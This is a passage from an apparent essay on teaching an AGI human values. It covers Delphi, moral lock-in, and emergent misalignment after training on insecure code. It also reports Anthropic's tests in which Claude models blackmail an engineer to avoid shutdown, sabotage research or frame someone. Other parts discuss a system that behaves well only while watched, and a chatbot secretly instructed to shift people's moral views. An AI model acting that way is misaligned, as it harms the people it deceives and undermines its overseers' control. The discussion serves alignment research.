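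Existing codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 of them, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed considerably on what these words mean and how to apply them. Companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of organisation, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus. His reply therefore gives designers a good aim, but they still need to decide who must accept the principles and who interprets them when people disagree.

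### Choosing without knowing who you are

Another reply, which Gabriel also takes from Rawls, is to ask what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or even their own moral beliefs. They couldn't favour themselves, so the rules they chose should be fair. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. A stronger version of that objection would require AI to benefit the worst-off most.

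This helps with the problem of numbers, because a person who might turn out to need dialysis has a reason to take the patients' interests seriously. But the veil alone doesn't decide the case. Someone behind it has a 1 per cent chance of being a patient. If the town keeps the pool, their expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If it keeps the night supply, their expected loss is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198. A person who wanted the best average result would choose the pool, and the economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind a veil should reason this way. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst possible position, which favours the patients. So the choice between adding up losses and protecting the worst-off depends on how much risk people behind the veil should accept.

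The veil of ignorance also doesn't settle who has moral standing, because someone must decide who the people behind it might turn out to be before they start reasoning. People who know they will be humans alive today have no selfish reason to restrain factory farming or save resources for later centuries. If they might turn out to be a cow or someone born in 2300, they would choose very different rules.

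### Letting communities differ

Perhaps a system doesn't need one set of values. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it could follow local patterns of approval. Gabriel considers a related idea, that an AI could follow the principles of justice its society endorses. People would then live under rules they had accepted, and a self-driving car in Japan could be more careful of pedestrians than one in Britain without either country imposing its values on the other.

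This works best where what one community does has little effect on the others, as with etiquette, funerals and the tone of a conversation. It works less well for an AGI that influences the climate or the world economy, since communities that disagree would still have to live with the same result. Gabriel adds that some local practices are oppressive, and that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI however they like there.

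Whether local variation is a good solution or only a compromise depends partly on whether morality is relative or universal. *The Relativistic Car* explains that if one culture thinks an action is right and another thinks it is wrong, a relativist can say that it is right for members of the first culture and wrong for members of the second, while a universalist has to say that one culture is mistaken. A universalist might still let each culture have its own version of the system, for the sake of peace or humility, but would have to accept that some versions were teaching errors.

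Communities are also hard to define. The Moral Machine's three clusters of countries showed about the same weak preference for saving pedestrians, so a system adjusted for each cluster would have missed the difference between Japan and Britain. A system adjusted for each country would miss differences between regions, religions and families. At each level, the designer has to decide who speaks for the community and what happens to members who disagree. A woman who objects to how her village treats widows may want the system to follow someone else's norms, but letting her choose would undermine the village's right to its own norms.

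### Would a small team avoid the problem?

Supporters of contact with humanity can reply that if nobody consults the public, the system gets the developers' values. The same three questions still get answered. Only the developers have standing, their values are measured through their own discussions, and whoever makes the final decision combines them. Baum says that when someone builds an AI alone and chooses its ethics, that person is the only one with standing. He also notes that the people who develop AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds.

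The rejoinder succeeds against anyone who would leave the choice to experts because no method is neutral, but it doesn't show that a crowd will choose better. A small team could decide to protect animals and future generations, while a system that learned from most living people might do little for either. Baum concludes from his own argument that decisions such as whether to count future people can matter more than whether the system learns from society at all.

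A small team can also state and defend its decisions. When a system learns from millions of people, it is easier to overlook the decisions about whose views to exclude and how much weight to give the rest, because the result looks like public opinion.

Gabriel argues that consulting people can add legitimacy. A principle may be justified even if nobody has voted for it, but people's endorsement makes it binding in a way that a developer's good judgement can't. He thinks this matters most for systems that make decisions for whole countries or the world. Legitimacy is a reason to involve many people even if they choose no better than a small team would. However, they would first have to accept some way of voting, and Arrow's theorem applies to that choice too.

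## Would it learn people's moral errors, and change the people it learns from?

Even if people agreed on whose views to count and how to combine them, the result could be badly wrong, because large majorities have approved of terrible things. In 1750, for example, slavery was legal across much of the world, and most people with any public voice defended it or took it for granted. A system that learned faithfully from them would have learned to return runaway slaves to their owners.

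Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, give twentieth-century homophobia as another example of moral error, and note that majorities in some parts of Europe still hold anti-Roma views. They expect later generations to judge some of our beliefs as harshly as we judge these. We don't know which ones, so developers can't simply filter them out.

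Supporters of wide contact can reasonably reply that the teachers in 1750 should have included enslaved people. A system that had talked with them would at least have heard the case against slavery. But enslaved people were a minority, few could have spoken freely, and averaging opinions would have favored the majority's view.

### Approval and rightness

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On their view, slavery was wrong in 1750, and public approval was a bad measure of that fact because most of the people measured shared the same error. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist. Most still want to say that slaveholders were mistaken, so they look for the mistake in the slaveholders' own outlook. Many slaveholders had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many professed principles, such as the Golden Rule, that slavery plainly broke.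 Someone who thinks "right" just means "approved of here" will find it harder to call the slaveholders mistaken, because on that view the abolitionists were wrong until their society came to approve of their position.

Talat and colleagues contrast moral judgement with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can verify. In their view, a society forms its ethics through debate and dissent, which an average of opinions at one moment leaves out.

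A moral realist could reject that account and still face the same practical difficulty. Even if there are moral truths, nobody has an independent way to measure them, so a developer can't check how far the crowd's judgments are from the truth. On either view, approval is only fallible evidence about what is right.

### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, shows what a system learns from approval alone. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on the crowd judgements in the Commonsense Norm Bank. It takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

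In situations it had not seen in training, Delphi matched the crowd's verdict 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the period. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent after seeing some examples, and that Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of its training data. So the models Delphi was built from probably already contained much of this knowledge, as Alizadeh and colleagues later found with newer models.

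Some of its failures came from bad learning. The public sent it more than four million queries, and according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors could fairly easily get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers. The website added a disclaimer within days. Few of the crowdworkers would have approved of genocide, so better training should reduce errors like these.

Other failures came from the crowdworkers whose judgements Delphi had learned. They were mostly white, educated Americans, and Delphi called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi's answers to standard questionnaires about morality tended to mirror the principles associated with the crowdworkers' demographic groups.

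The 92.8 per cent figure can't reveal a popular moral error, because the same crowd supplied both the training judgements and the test answers. A Delphi trained and tested on the judgements of Virginia planters in 1750 could have scored just as well while approving of slavery.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether Delphi would affirm the human rights of different groups, as Alizadeh and colleagues did with their models. It failed in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people and others defined by their social position. When the researchers changed statements like "poor people have the right to own property" to say that they *should* have it, the failures fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi had apparently learned some of the difference between how people are treated and how the crowd thinks they should be treated, which is useful because people's ideals are often better than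 their habits.

Talat and colleagues consider any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". A system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, although Delphi's makers said it only described moral opinion. Nobody can argue with Delphi, and no particular person is responsible for what it says. The critics call the method "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting them debate.

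The 2025 version presents Delphi as a predictor of what American participants would say, and accepts that a model trained only on crowd judgements will absorb the crowd's prejudices. That is a fair description of a research tool, but it wouldn't help much with an AGI. An AGI would have to act, and if it acted on a prediction of public opinion, it would be treating that opinion as right. Talat and colleagues would rather build safety into machines, the way engineers build seat belts into cars, than have machines reason about morality. This seems sensible for a narrow product, but an AGI would meet many situations its designers had not planned for.

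### Weighting considered judgements

One way to improve on raw opinion is to trust people's more careful judgements over their quick ones. Jiang and colleagues take their framework from Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect many people's judgements on many cases and look for the pattern behind them. He later added that theorists have to "work from both ends". They should sometimes revise a principle to fit a firm judgement about a case, and sometimes reject a popular judgement because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium.

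The researchers tried a simple version of this. Their program splits a description, such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole, on paraphrases and on each part. It then adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and looks for the set of verdicts with the least contradiction. In this example, the rule against killing and most of Delphi's verdicts count against the genocide, so the program discards the verdicts that conflict with them.

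This helps when people accept a rule but forget to apply it, and helps less when they have a settled excuse for not applying it. Slaveholders, for example, also had rules against cruelty and theft, but didn't think those rules protected the enslaved in the same way.

A developer could also give more weight to judgements that people make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. That would have reduced the influence of slaveholders, who profited from slavery, but also of the enslaved, who had more at stake than anyone. Time to reflect didn't guarantee good judgement either, since educated people wrote long and careful defences of slavery. A better test might be whether someone has listened to the people a practice affects and can answer their objections.

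### Learning how views change

Another approach is to learn how people revise their moral views as well as what they believe now. *ProgressGym* (2024) can be used to test this, with nine centuries of historical text and 18 historical language models. Its three tasks are to keep up with values as they change, predict the next change, and manage how people and AI systems alter each other's values. It includes basic methods for comparison, and researchers can submit better ones.

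Suppose approval of some cruel practice falls from 80 to 65 to 50 per cent over three generations. A system that follows current opinion would match the 50 per cent, while one that extends the trend would move to 35. If approval were rising instead, the second system would approve of the practice more than the public does. A system could therefore predict moral change well without recognising moral progress.

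To tell them apart, the system would need to know why people changed their minds. Hearing from victims, correcting a false belief and noticing a double standard are better reasons than fear or propaganda. People's arguments and their opponents' replies are probably more informative than trends in moral vocabulary. But the written record is limited, because few people could write for most of those nine centuries. Societies also copied one another, so history contains few independent examples of great moral change.

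In *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis*, Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025) hopes that an advanced AI could find moral patterns too subtle for people to see. Such a pattern would have to appear across cultures, be coherent, apply to new cases and stay stable over time. He has not tested this hypothesis. Acceptance of slavery would have met at least two of his conditions for much of recorded history, since it was widespread and long-lasting.

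### Staying uncertain

A system could also give each moral theory a probability and choose the action with the best average result across them, instead of committing to one theory.

A system in 1750 might be 95 per cent confident in the prevailing view, that returning a runaway slave does a small good, worth 1, and 5 per cent confident in the abolitionist view, that it is a grave wrong, worth −100. The weighted average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so the system refuses. It would refuse at any confidence in the abolitionist view above about 1 per cent. This is an advantage over majority rule, because a minority's view can prevent a serious wrong long before that view becomes popular.

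The same arithmetic lets anyone sway the system by claiming that enough is at stake. A sect that considered blood transfusions wrong and scored them at −1,000,000 could stop them all, even if the system thought the sect was almost certainly mistaken. The system would need some limit on how large a claim can be, but there is no agreed way to compare one theory's units with another's.

The system also needs a way to assign probabilities to moral theories. If it bases them on how many people hold each theory, it is again relying on popular opinion, and a view that nobody has yet put forward gets no weight. Uncertainty is most useful as a reason to avoid actions that can't be undone and to keep listening to people who object.

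### When the system changes its teachers

All these methods treat people's opinions as something the system observes. A system that talks with a large share of humanity will also change those opinions. Changing them is not bad in itself, since abolitionists did it too, but it affects what the system can learn afterwards.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues tested how easily a chatbot can shift moral judgements. They studied 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the situation again.

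For four of the situations, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5, and for strictness if they had given less than 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Forty-seven participants rated everything again about two weeks later.

| Conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
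|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

These effects are large by the usual standards. For leniency they were 0.83 standard deviations just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness they were 1.58 and 2.27, though the last figure is 2.07 in the paper's abstract. The results on how much punishment people wanted were weak and inconsistent. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that chatted about pets, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

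The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the strictness result. Unusually high or low ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot was pushing in the same direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the high and low ratings in the unrelated chats. Neither group changed over the five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. But the high ratings fell over the next two weeks without any persuasion, and the later increases in the effect were not statistically significant, so there is little reason to believe that it grew stronger with time.

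The experiment also had no human persuaders, so it can't show that a chatbot is better at this than a friend. Most chatbots aren't instructed to change anyone's morals, but they can still do so by accident. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, chatbots' flattery left people less willing to make amends after a quarrel.

### The feedback loop

A small shift matters more if the system then learns from the people it has shifted. Suppose people's views on some moral question lie on a scale from 0 to 100. In each round, everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the system's view:

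new view = old view + 0.1 × (system's view − old view)

The system then retrains on the public's average view. Even if it learns and reports that average perfectly, everyone moves closer to the average, which itself never changes. After 10 rounds, the differences between people are 35 per cent of their original size, and after 20 rounds they are 12 per cent. By then, the minority whose objections might have exposed an error has almost disappeared.

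Now suppose that training always leaves the system 5 points above the average. Something like this is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues found that released models lean away from traditional values. The public then moves up half a point each round, or 10 points after 20 rounds, and the system moves with it. A developer who compared the two would find the same 5-point gap every time, and might conclude that nothing had changed.

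People's own experience and their conversations with one another would pull them back towards what they would have thought without the system. Suppose that they also move some fraction of the way there in each round.

| Pull of independent experience | Lasting shift in the average | Share of original differences that survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit (0.5 points a round) | Almost none |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 33% |
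| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 67% |

These numbers only illustrate how the loop works. Nobody has measured either pull over years of ordinary use, and the Hong Kong experiment covered one push and a two-week wait.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop in which people also become too confident. In its model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown quantity. People make their own observations and consult an AI that learns from everyone. They treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier, so they count their own beliefs twice.

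Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. Each time existing confidence passes from the public to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If this product is below 1, the existing confidence fades and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the existing confidence grows faster than the evidence, and the whole group becomes certain of a false answer.

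With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights are above 0.1. Adding teachers would therefore make the problem worse if the weight given to each stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI divided a fixed total weight among its teachers, the number of teachers would cancel out, and the product would depend on that total and on how much people trusted the AI.

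The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents discussing topics such as the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The agents began in two opposing camps. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that in fact summarised their own views, and after 200 rounds nearly all of them agreed. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows that the mechanism can work in ordinary language, but not how people would behave.

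Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new GPT versions were released, and stayed lower. In other cases, variety increased over time. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks. People who use fewer concepts with a chatbot also don't necessarily hold fewer moral opinions. So far, this is weak evidence that AI systems are already entrenching moral views.

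Qiu and colleagues mention forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that a model acquires independently of people. These forces are probably weaker in ethics than in science, because a moral belief is harder to check by measurement than a belief about, for example, the weight of an ox.

### Keeping the source independent

The system needs some evidence about people's views that it hasn't influenced. The simplest way to get it is to ask people what they think before the system tells them anything, though this works only for the first conversation on a subject. After that, a developer could compare regular users with people who rarely use the system. But infrequent users will become scarcer and less typical as use spreads, and the system could still influence them through friends who use it. A developer who can introduce the system gradually could choose at random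 who gets it later, which would make the comparison much fairer.

The system also shouldn't treat people's agreement as confirmation if its own arguments may have persuaded them. If participants in the Hong Kong experiment really didn't notice this influence, the system can't rely on people to report it. Records of who heard which argument, and when, would be more reliable, but keeping them would mean storing many details of people's private moral conversations. Reports of what happened to someone are also safer evidence than moral judgments, since a system can more easily convince a patient that her treatment was fair than that she didn't wait nine hours.

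Text from before chatbots became common is free of this influence, so developers could keep it as a fixed point of comparison. But it also contains its writers' moral errors. A system that returned to it whenever the public's views changed would resist moral progress as firmly as it resisted changes it had caused itself.

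## Would a system taught by people come to hold their values?

Supporters of teaching an AGI often compare it to bringing up a child. Parents praise, scold, explain and set an example, and most children end up with values that they keep after leaving home. A system that spent years with people who taught it this way might also come to hold lasting values, or it might learn exactly what people value without caring about it.

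### An upbringing in stages

At the AGI-08 conference in 2008, Goertzel and Bugaj presented a theory of how such a system's ethics might develop. It combines Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral development in people, which centres on justice and reasoning, with Carol Gilligan's, which centres on empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Pitt describe the theory's four stages. In the last column's invented example, the system has promised to look after a neighbour's dog and then gets a more interesting offer.

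| Stage | Typical features | What it might do about the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Erratic empathy, no consistent regard for others | Keeps or breaks the promise on impulse |
| Conventional | Grasps the Golden Rule and the idea of law; feels most for those like itself | Keeps the promise because people are supposed to |
| Mature | Fits its principles together; uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people | Keeps it for a stranger too, but would break it to get someone to hospital |
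| Enlightened | Gives up moral certainty, feels compassion for all sentient beings, stays open to changing its deepest beliefs | Also considers the dog, and checks whether it is making excuses |

Children learn to share before they can discuss justice, but a language model can explain Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow, before anyone has trained it to treat people well. A teacher who judged the model's stage of moral development from what it said would therefore overestimate it.

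Goertzel and Pitt later revised the theory. They now thought a mature system would have to combine six kinds of ethical knowledge, each linked to a kind of memory that psychologists study in people. They also listed a form of communication suited to each.

| Memory | Ethical knowledge | How a teacher might convey it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a case by its likeness to earlier ones | Acting out or describing a scene |
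| Sensorimotor (sensation and movement) | Feeling what another person feels | Making an image or sound that produces a similar experience |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Explaining in words |
| Procedural (skills) | Doing right by habit | Giving a demonstration to imitate |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Recognising when an ethical question has come up | Pointing |
| Intentional (goals) | Deciding when an end justifies the means | Saying what one is trying to do |

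A system could be strong in one of these and weak in another. For example, it might reason well about privacy and still paste a patient's address into a public document because it didn't notice that privacy was at stake.

Goertzel and Pitt's rules for teaching follow from this. Teachers should fit lessons to the system's stage and explain each reward or reproach. They should also act on what they teach, because otherwise the system's memories of their conduct will contradict what they told it. The lessons should concern situations the system actually meets, or its memories won't be similar enough to new cases to help. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted to repeat the teaching in every game world and robot body the system used, so that it could work out what the lessons had in common.

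Under the proposal, OpenCog would start learning with a goal system that at first seeks its teacher's approval. This gives the system a reason to pay attention, but it could win approval either by behaving well or by appearing to. Children can do the same, yet most learn more than how to appear good, and the reason they do matters for whether OpenCog would too.

### What the child brings

Yudkowsky has argued since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that AI and human psychology are likely to differ. *Detached Lever Fallacy* applies this to upbringing. Its name comes from the plot of an old television show, as described to him by someone else, in which a spaceship crew captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pulls a lever off the alien ship's bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery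 it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks a kindly upbringing is like the lever because it depends on machinery that a human child inherits.

He compares this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but only because the animal has genes for sensing cold and for linking that sense to its fur. That takes more genetic machinery than growing a thick coat in all weather. In the same way, a child who becomes kind when people treat it kindly needs more built-in machinery than one who would be kind regardless. Children also do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a true language, with a grammar the mixture lacked.

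Yudkowsky concludes that a system designed only to maximise the number of paperclips would still do so if loving parents raised it. To get a better result, its designers would have to build in the right response to kindness. He thinks it would be easier to program a system to be kind whatever its upbringing, so anyone who can't do that can't build one that responds rightly to kindness either.

Bugaj and Goertzel warn that if people place rigid limits on an AGI's growth, it may turn on them like "a bratty or malicious teenager". Yudkowsky argues that resentment of low status is a human response that evolved in tribes, and that an AI would have it only if programmers wrote it in. That conclusion is probably too hasty for a system trained on human text, which contains a great deal of resentment.

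Goertzel and Pitt accept much of the objection. They trace human empathy partly to an infant's physical contact with its parents and to people's ability to match their breathing to that of others nearby. An AGI in a game or a chat window lacks both. They also don't want to copy human motivation closely, because people with great power and no oversight often abuse it, and because nobody can predict how human-like motives would work in a mind that could outwit everyone else. They would rather give the system explicit goals and use teaching to fill in what those goals mean.

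Both sides therefore think that developers must build something into the system for the teaching to work on. Goertzel and Pitt expect to learn what that is by building early systems, teaching them and revising the design. Yudkowsky thinks that designing a system to respond to teaching in the right way is the main problem, and that people hide its difficulty by calling it "learning".

### Knowing and caring

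In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an edited chatroom conversation, the writer Scott Alexander asks what a child learns when its parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". He suggests that most people learn some of both, and a few learn only the second.

A parent who is always watching can't tell which lesson the child has learned. Suppose a system gains 1 point from a theft that nobody notices and loses 10 if someone catches it. If the chance of getting caught is p, stealing is worth this much on average:

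(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

A system that only wants to avoid getting caught will refrain from stealing whenever p, the chance of being caught, is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If its teachers catch one theft in five, it will behave just as well as a system that objects to stealing. The two will produce identical training records, so training has nothing to correct. They will begin to behave differently if the selfish system learns to hide its thefts well enough, or becomes so powerful that punishment no longer harms it.

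Good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence of a system's values when the system is very capable than when it is clumsy, because a clumsy system would probably get caught if it tried to cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann identified the same difficulty in learning people's values from their behaviour, but here people are trying to learn the system's values. They have an advantage, because developers can examine a model's internal workings in far more detail than anyone can examine a living brain.

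Alexander offers a hopeful account of why children come to object to stealing. A five-year-old might try both "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught", but he is bad at judging when he will get caught, so "never steal" works better for him. By the time he could get away with theft, the rule has become a habit that he doesn't think to question. If this is right, it supports the idea that people should start teaching an AGI early, before it can cheat successfully.

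Yudkowsky doesn't believe that teaching alone gives children their values. People are better at working out whether someone has cheated than at solving a logically identical puzzle that doesn't involve cheating, which is usually explained by an inborn ability to detect cheats. He thinks human morality is built from parts like this. By his rough estimate, the genome has about 7.5 megabytes for the brain's wiring instructions, so evolution had to work through small changes to what was already there. Human brains could already predict other people by imagining being them. A small change that made people feel some of what they imagined would have helped them do one another favours and earn goodwill. Today's AI training methods adjust a far larger network directly, without that history or limit on space, so he doesn't expect them to produce the same result.

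Neither man has direct evidence about AI. Inborn abilities in people don't prove that a mind without them must learn the worse rule. But Alexander's account depends on the habit surviving everything the system learns later. A child's habits may survive because the child stops testing the rule, while developers who keep training a system to succeed at harder tasks may give it many new chances to discover that cheating works.

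### What a language model brings

Yudkowsky was criticising plans to raise "a little AI of unspecified internal source code". A developer today could reply that a language model has already learned to predict many passages in which people feel guilty, return favours or hold grudges, so it doesn't start from nothing. A lesson can affect behaviour it doesn't directly cover even if the model feels none of this.

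Some of the best evidence that a system could absorb values from its training comes from models trained on bad examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training only on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, by training models on incorrect advice, by rewarding them for gaming harmless tasks, and even by using data in which each item looked innocent.

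The training must have affected more than the model's coding, because a model that had learned only the literal lesson would have written worse code and otherwise stayed the same. Some researchers think the model had already learned to represent a malicious character, and that the insecure code strengthened this representation. Others think the model picks up the intention or context that the examples imply, or that the training process itself is the cause. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet choose between these explanations, because each rests on experiments with different data, models and methods.

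If either of the first two is right, pretraining supplies some of the machinery that Yudkowsky said was missing. But that machinery clearly differs from a child's. Some language models trained to write insecure code have started recommending human extinction, which a person given the same training would be unlikely to do.

Domingues and colleagues also ran a more careful test. They trained eight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained comparison models on the same requests with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. So the bad answers caused the change, not the extra training or the subject. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could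 misbehave in very different ways, though some of these differences may be due to chance because the researchers trained each model only once on each set. An earlier study they cite found that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reverse the effect. They trained a medium-sized model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first round of risky advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Just 40 examples of safe advice seemed to stop this, and the second round of risky advice did not bring the problem back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice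 could make the model misbehave again.

The apparent moral improvement was largely a response to the length of the answers. The study covers one model and mostly one subject, but any teacher may be sure of what a lesson was meant to convey and still be wrong about what the system learned from it.

What a model has already learned also seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before any bad training, and used this to partly predict how well its answers to each question would score afterwards. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the effect of a lesson depends on the learner, and it might help developers predict which lessons will go wrong.

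These experiments used high concentrations of bad examples, so we can't tell from them whether a few bad teachers in a large crowd would have the same effect. Known remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Some only hide it, so the models pass the usual tests but misbehave when a particular cue appears.

### Examples or reasons?

Good lessons can also fail to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The tests put a model in charge of a fictional task, with tools such as email, and tempt it to do something wrong. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 acted wrongly in 22 per cent of runs across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing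 someone for a crime.

Nearly all of the model's training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in an unfamiliar setting, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one of their checks, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which may mean that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character it had learned to play in chats.

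They then compared several kinds of extra training. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
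| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second row all showed the right action in situations much like the tests, yet they helped only a little. Adding reasons helped far more. The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the AI had no tools and faced no temptation itself. That result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The model had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

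This supports Goertzel and Pitt's rule that teachers should explain each reward or reproach. It also points to a weakness in ratings, because choosing training examples with the model that scores answers in RLHF worked even worse than choosing them by whether the AI had done the right thing. The researchers believe the scoring model was poor at recognising good behaviour in this setting. If they are right, even a very large number of people rating chats could teach a system little about how to act when it has access to someone's email.

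Training on scenarios like those in the tests is a poor substitute for broader training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent in the best version. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Yet models trained this way gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. The gap is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn a set of values as facts about a character without fully adopting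 them, though a model's statements about itself may not be reliable.

All this comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations and don't know whether the methods will work as well on more capable systems. Giving reasons also doesn't settle whether a model cares. A model that has learned to write out ethical arguments before it acts may act well because it continues its own text consistently. That could be enough for many purposes, but it might fail when the model acts without writing out its reasons or argues itself into a bad action.

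The results also don't show that a crowd teaches better than a few people, because the reasons the model learned from came from a language model following one company's document. The model did improve faster on the tests when the researchers added tools it never needed and more varied instructions to its training chats, but these changes varied the situations and not the teachers. Varied teachers would probably bring more varied situations. They would also bring conflicting reasons, and the experiments didn't test what a model learns from those.

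### Keeping values while changing

An AGI that came to hold good values could still lose them when it rewrote itself, so Goertzel and Pitt want its top-level goals to be stable. They suggest placing each goal in a network of related concepts, so that if something removed the goal, those concepts would still guide the system in roughly the same direction. Goertzel had similarly suggested in 2002 that values were more likely to survive self-modification if they formed a certain kind of network. Goertzel and Pitt would also give the system a top-level goal of better understanding its other top-level goals, so that when two conflicted, it could balance them instead of swinging from one to the other. They admit that none of this guarantees that a system will pursue its stated goals, because other processes inside it may interfere.

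Stability also conflicts with the highest stage of development they describe, in which a mind stays open to changing its deepest beliefs. A system that learned from the public of 1750 and kept its goals perfectly stable would still defend slavery. One compromise is to fix a broad aim, such as helping people, and let the system's understanding of it improve. But its idea of "helping" could then change so much that it no longer resembled the original one.

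Bugaj and Goertzel would rely more on persuasion. They think a system that can revise its beliefs will keep an ethical view only if it finds the view convincing each time it reconsiders it. They expect such a system to discard a rigid rule or a single command to be nice, so they want human teachers to offer good arguments and set a good example. This assumes that the system will keep judging arguments by something like human standards, but self-modification could change those standards.

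Slow self-improvement would let people correct mistakes as they occurred. Suppose each revision has a 1 per cent chance of damaging the system's values, and a human reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful revisions. If nothing repairs the damage later, review reduces the chance of lasting damage from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per revision.

| Revisions that people check | Chance that the values survive 100 revisions |
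|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One in ten, chosen at random | 40% |
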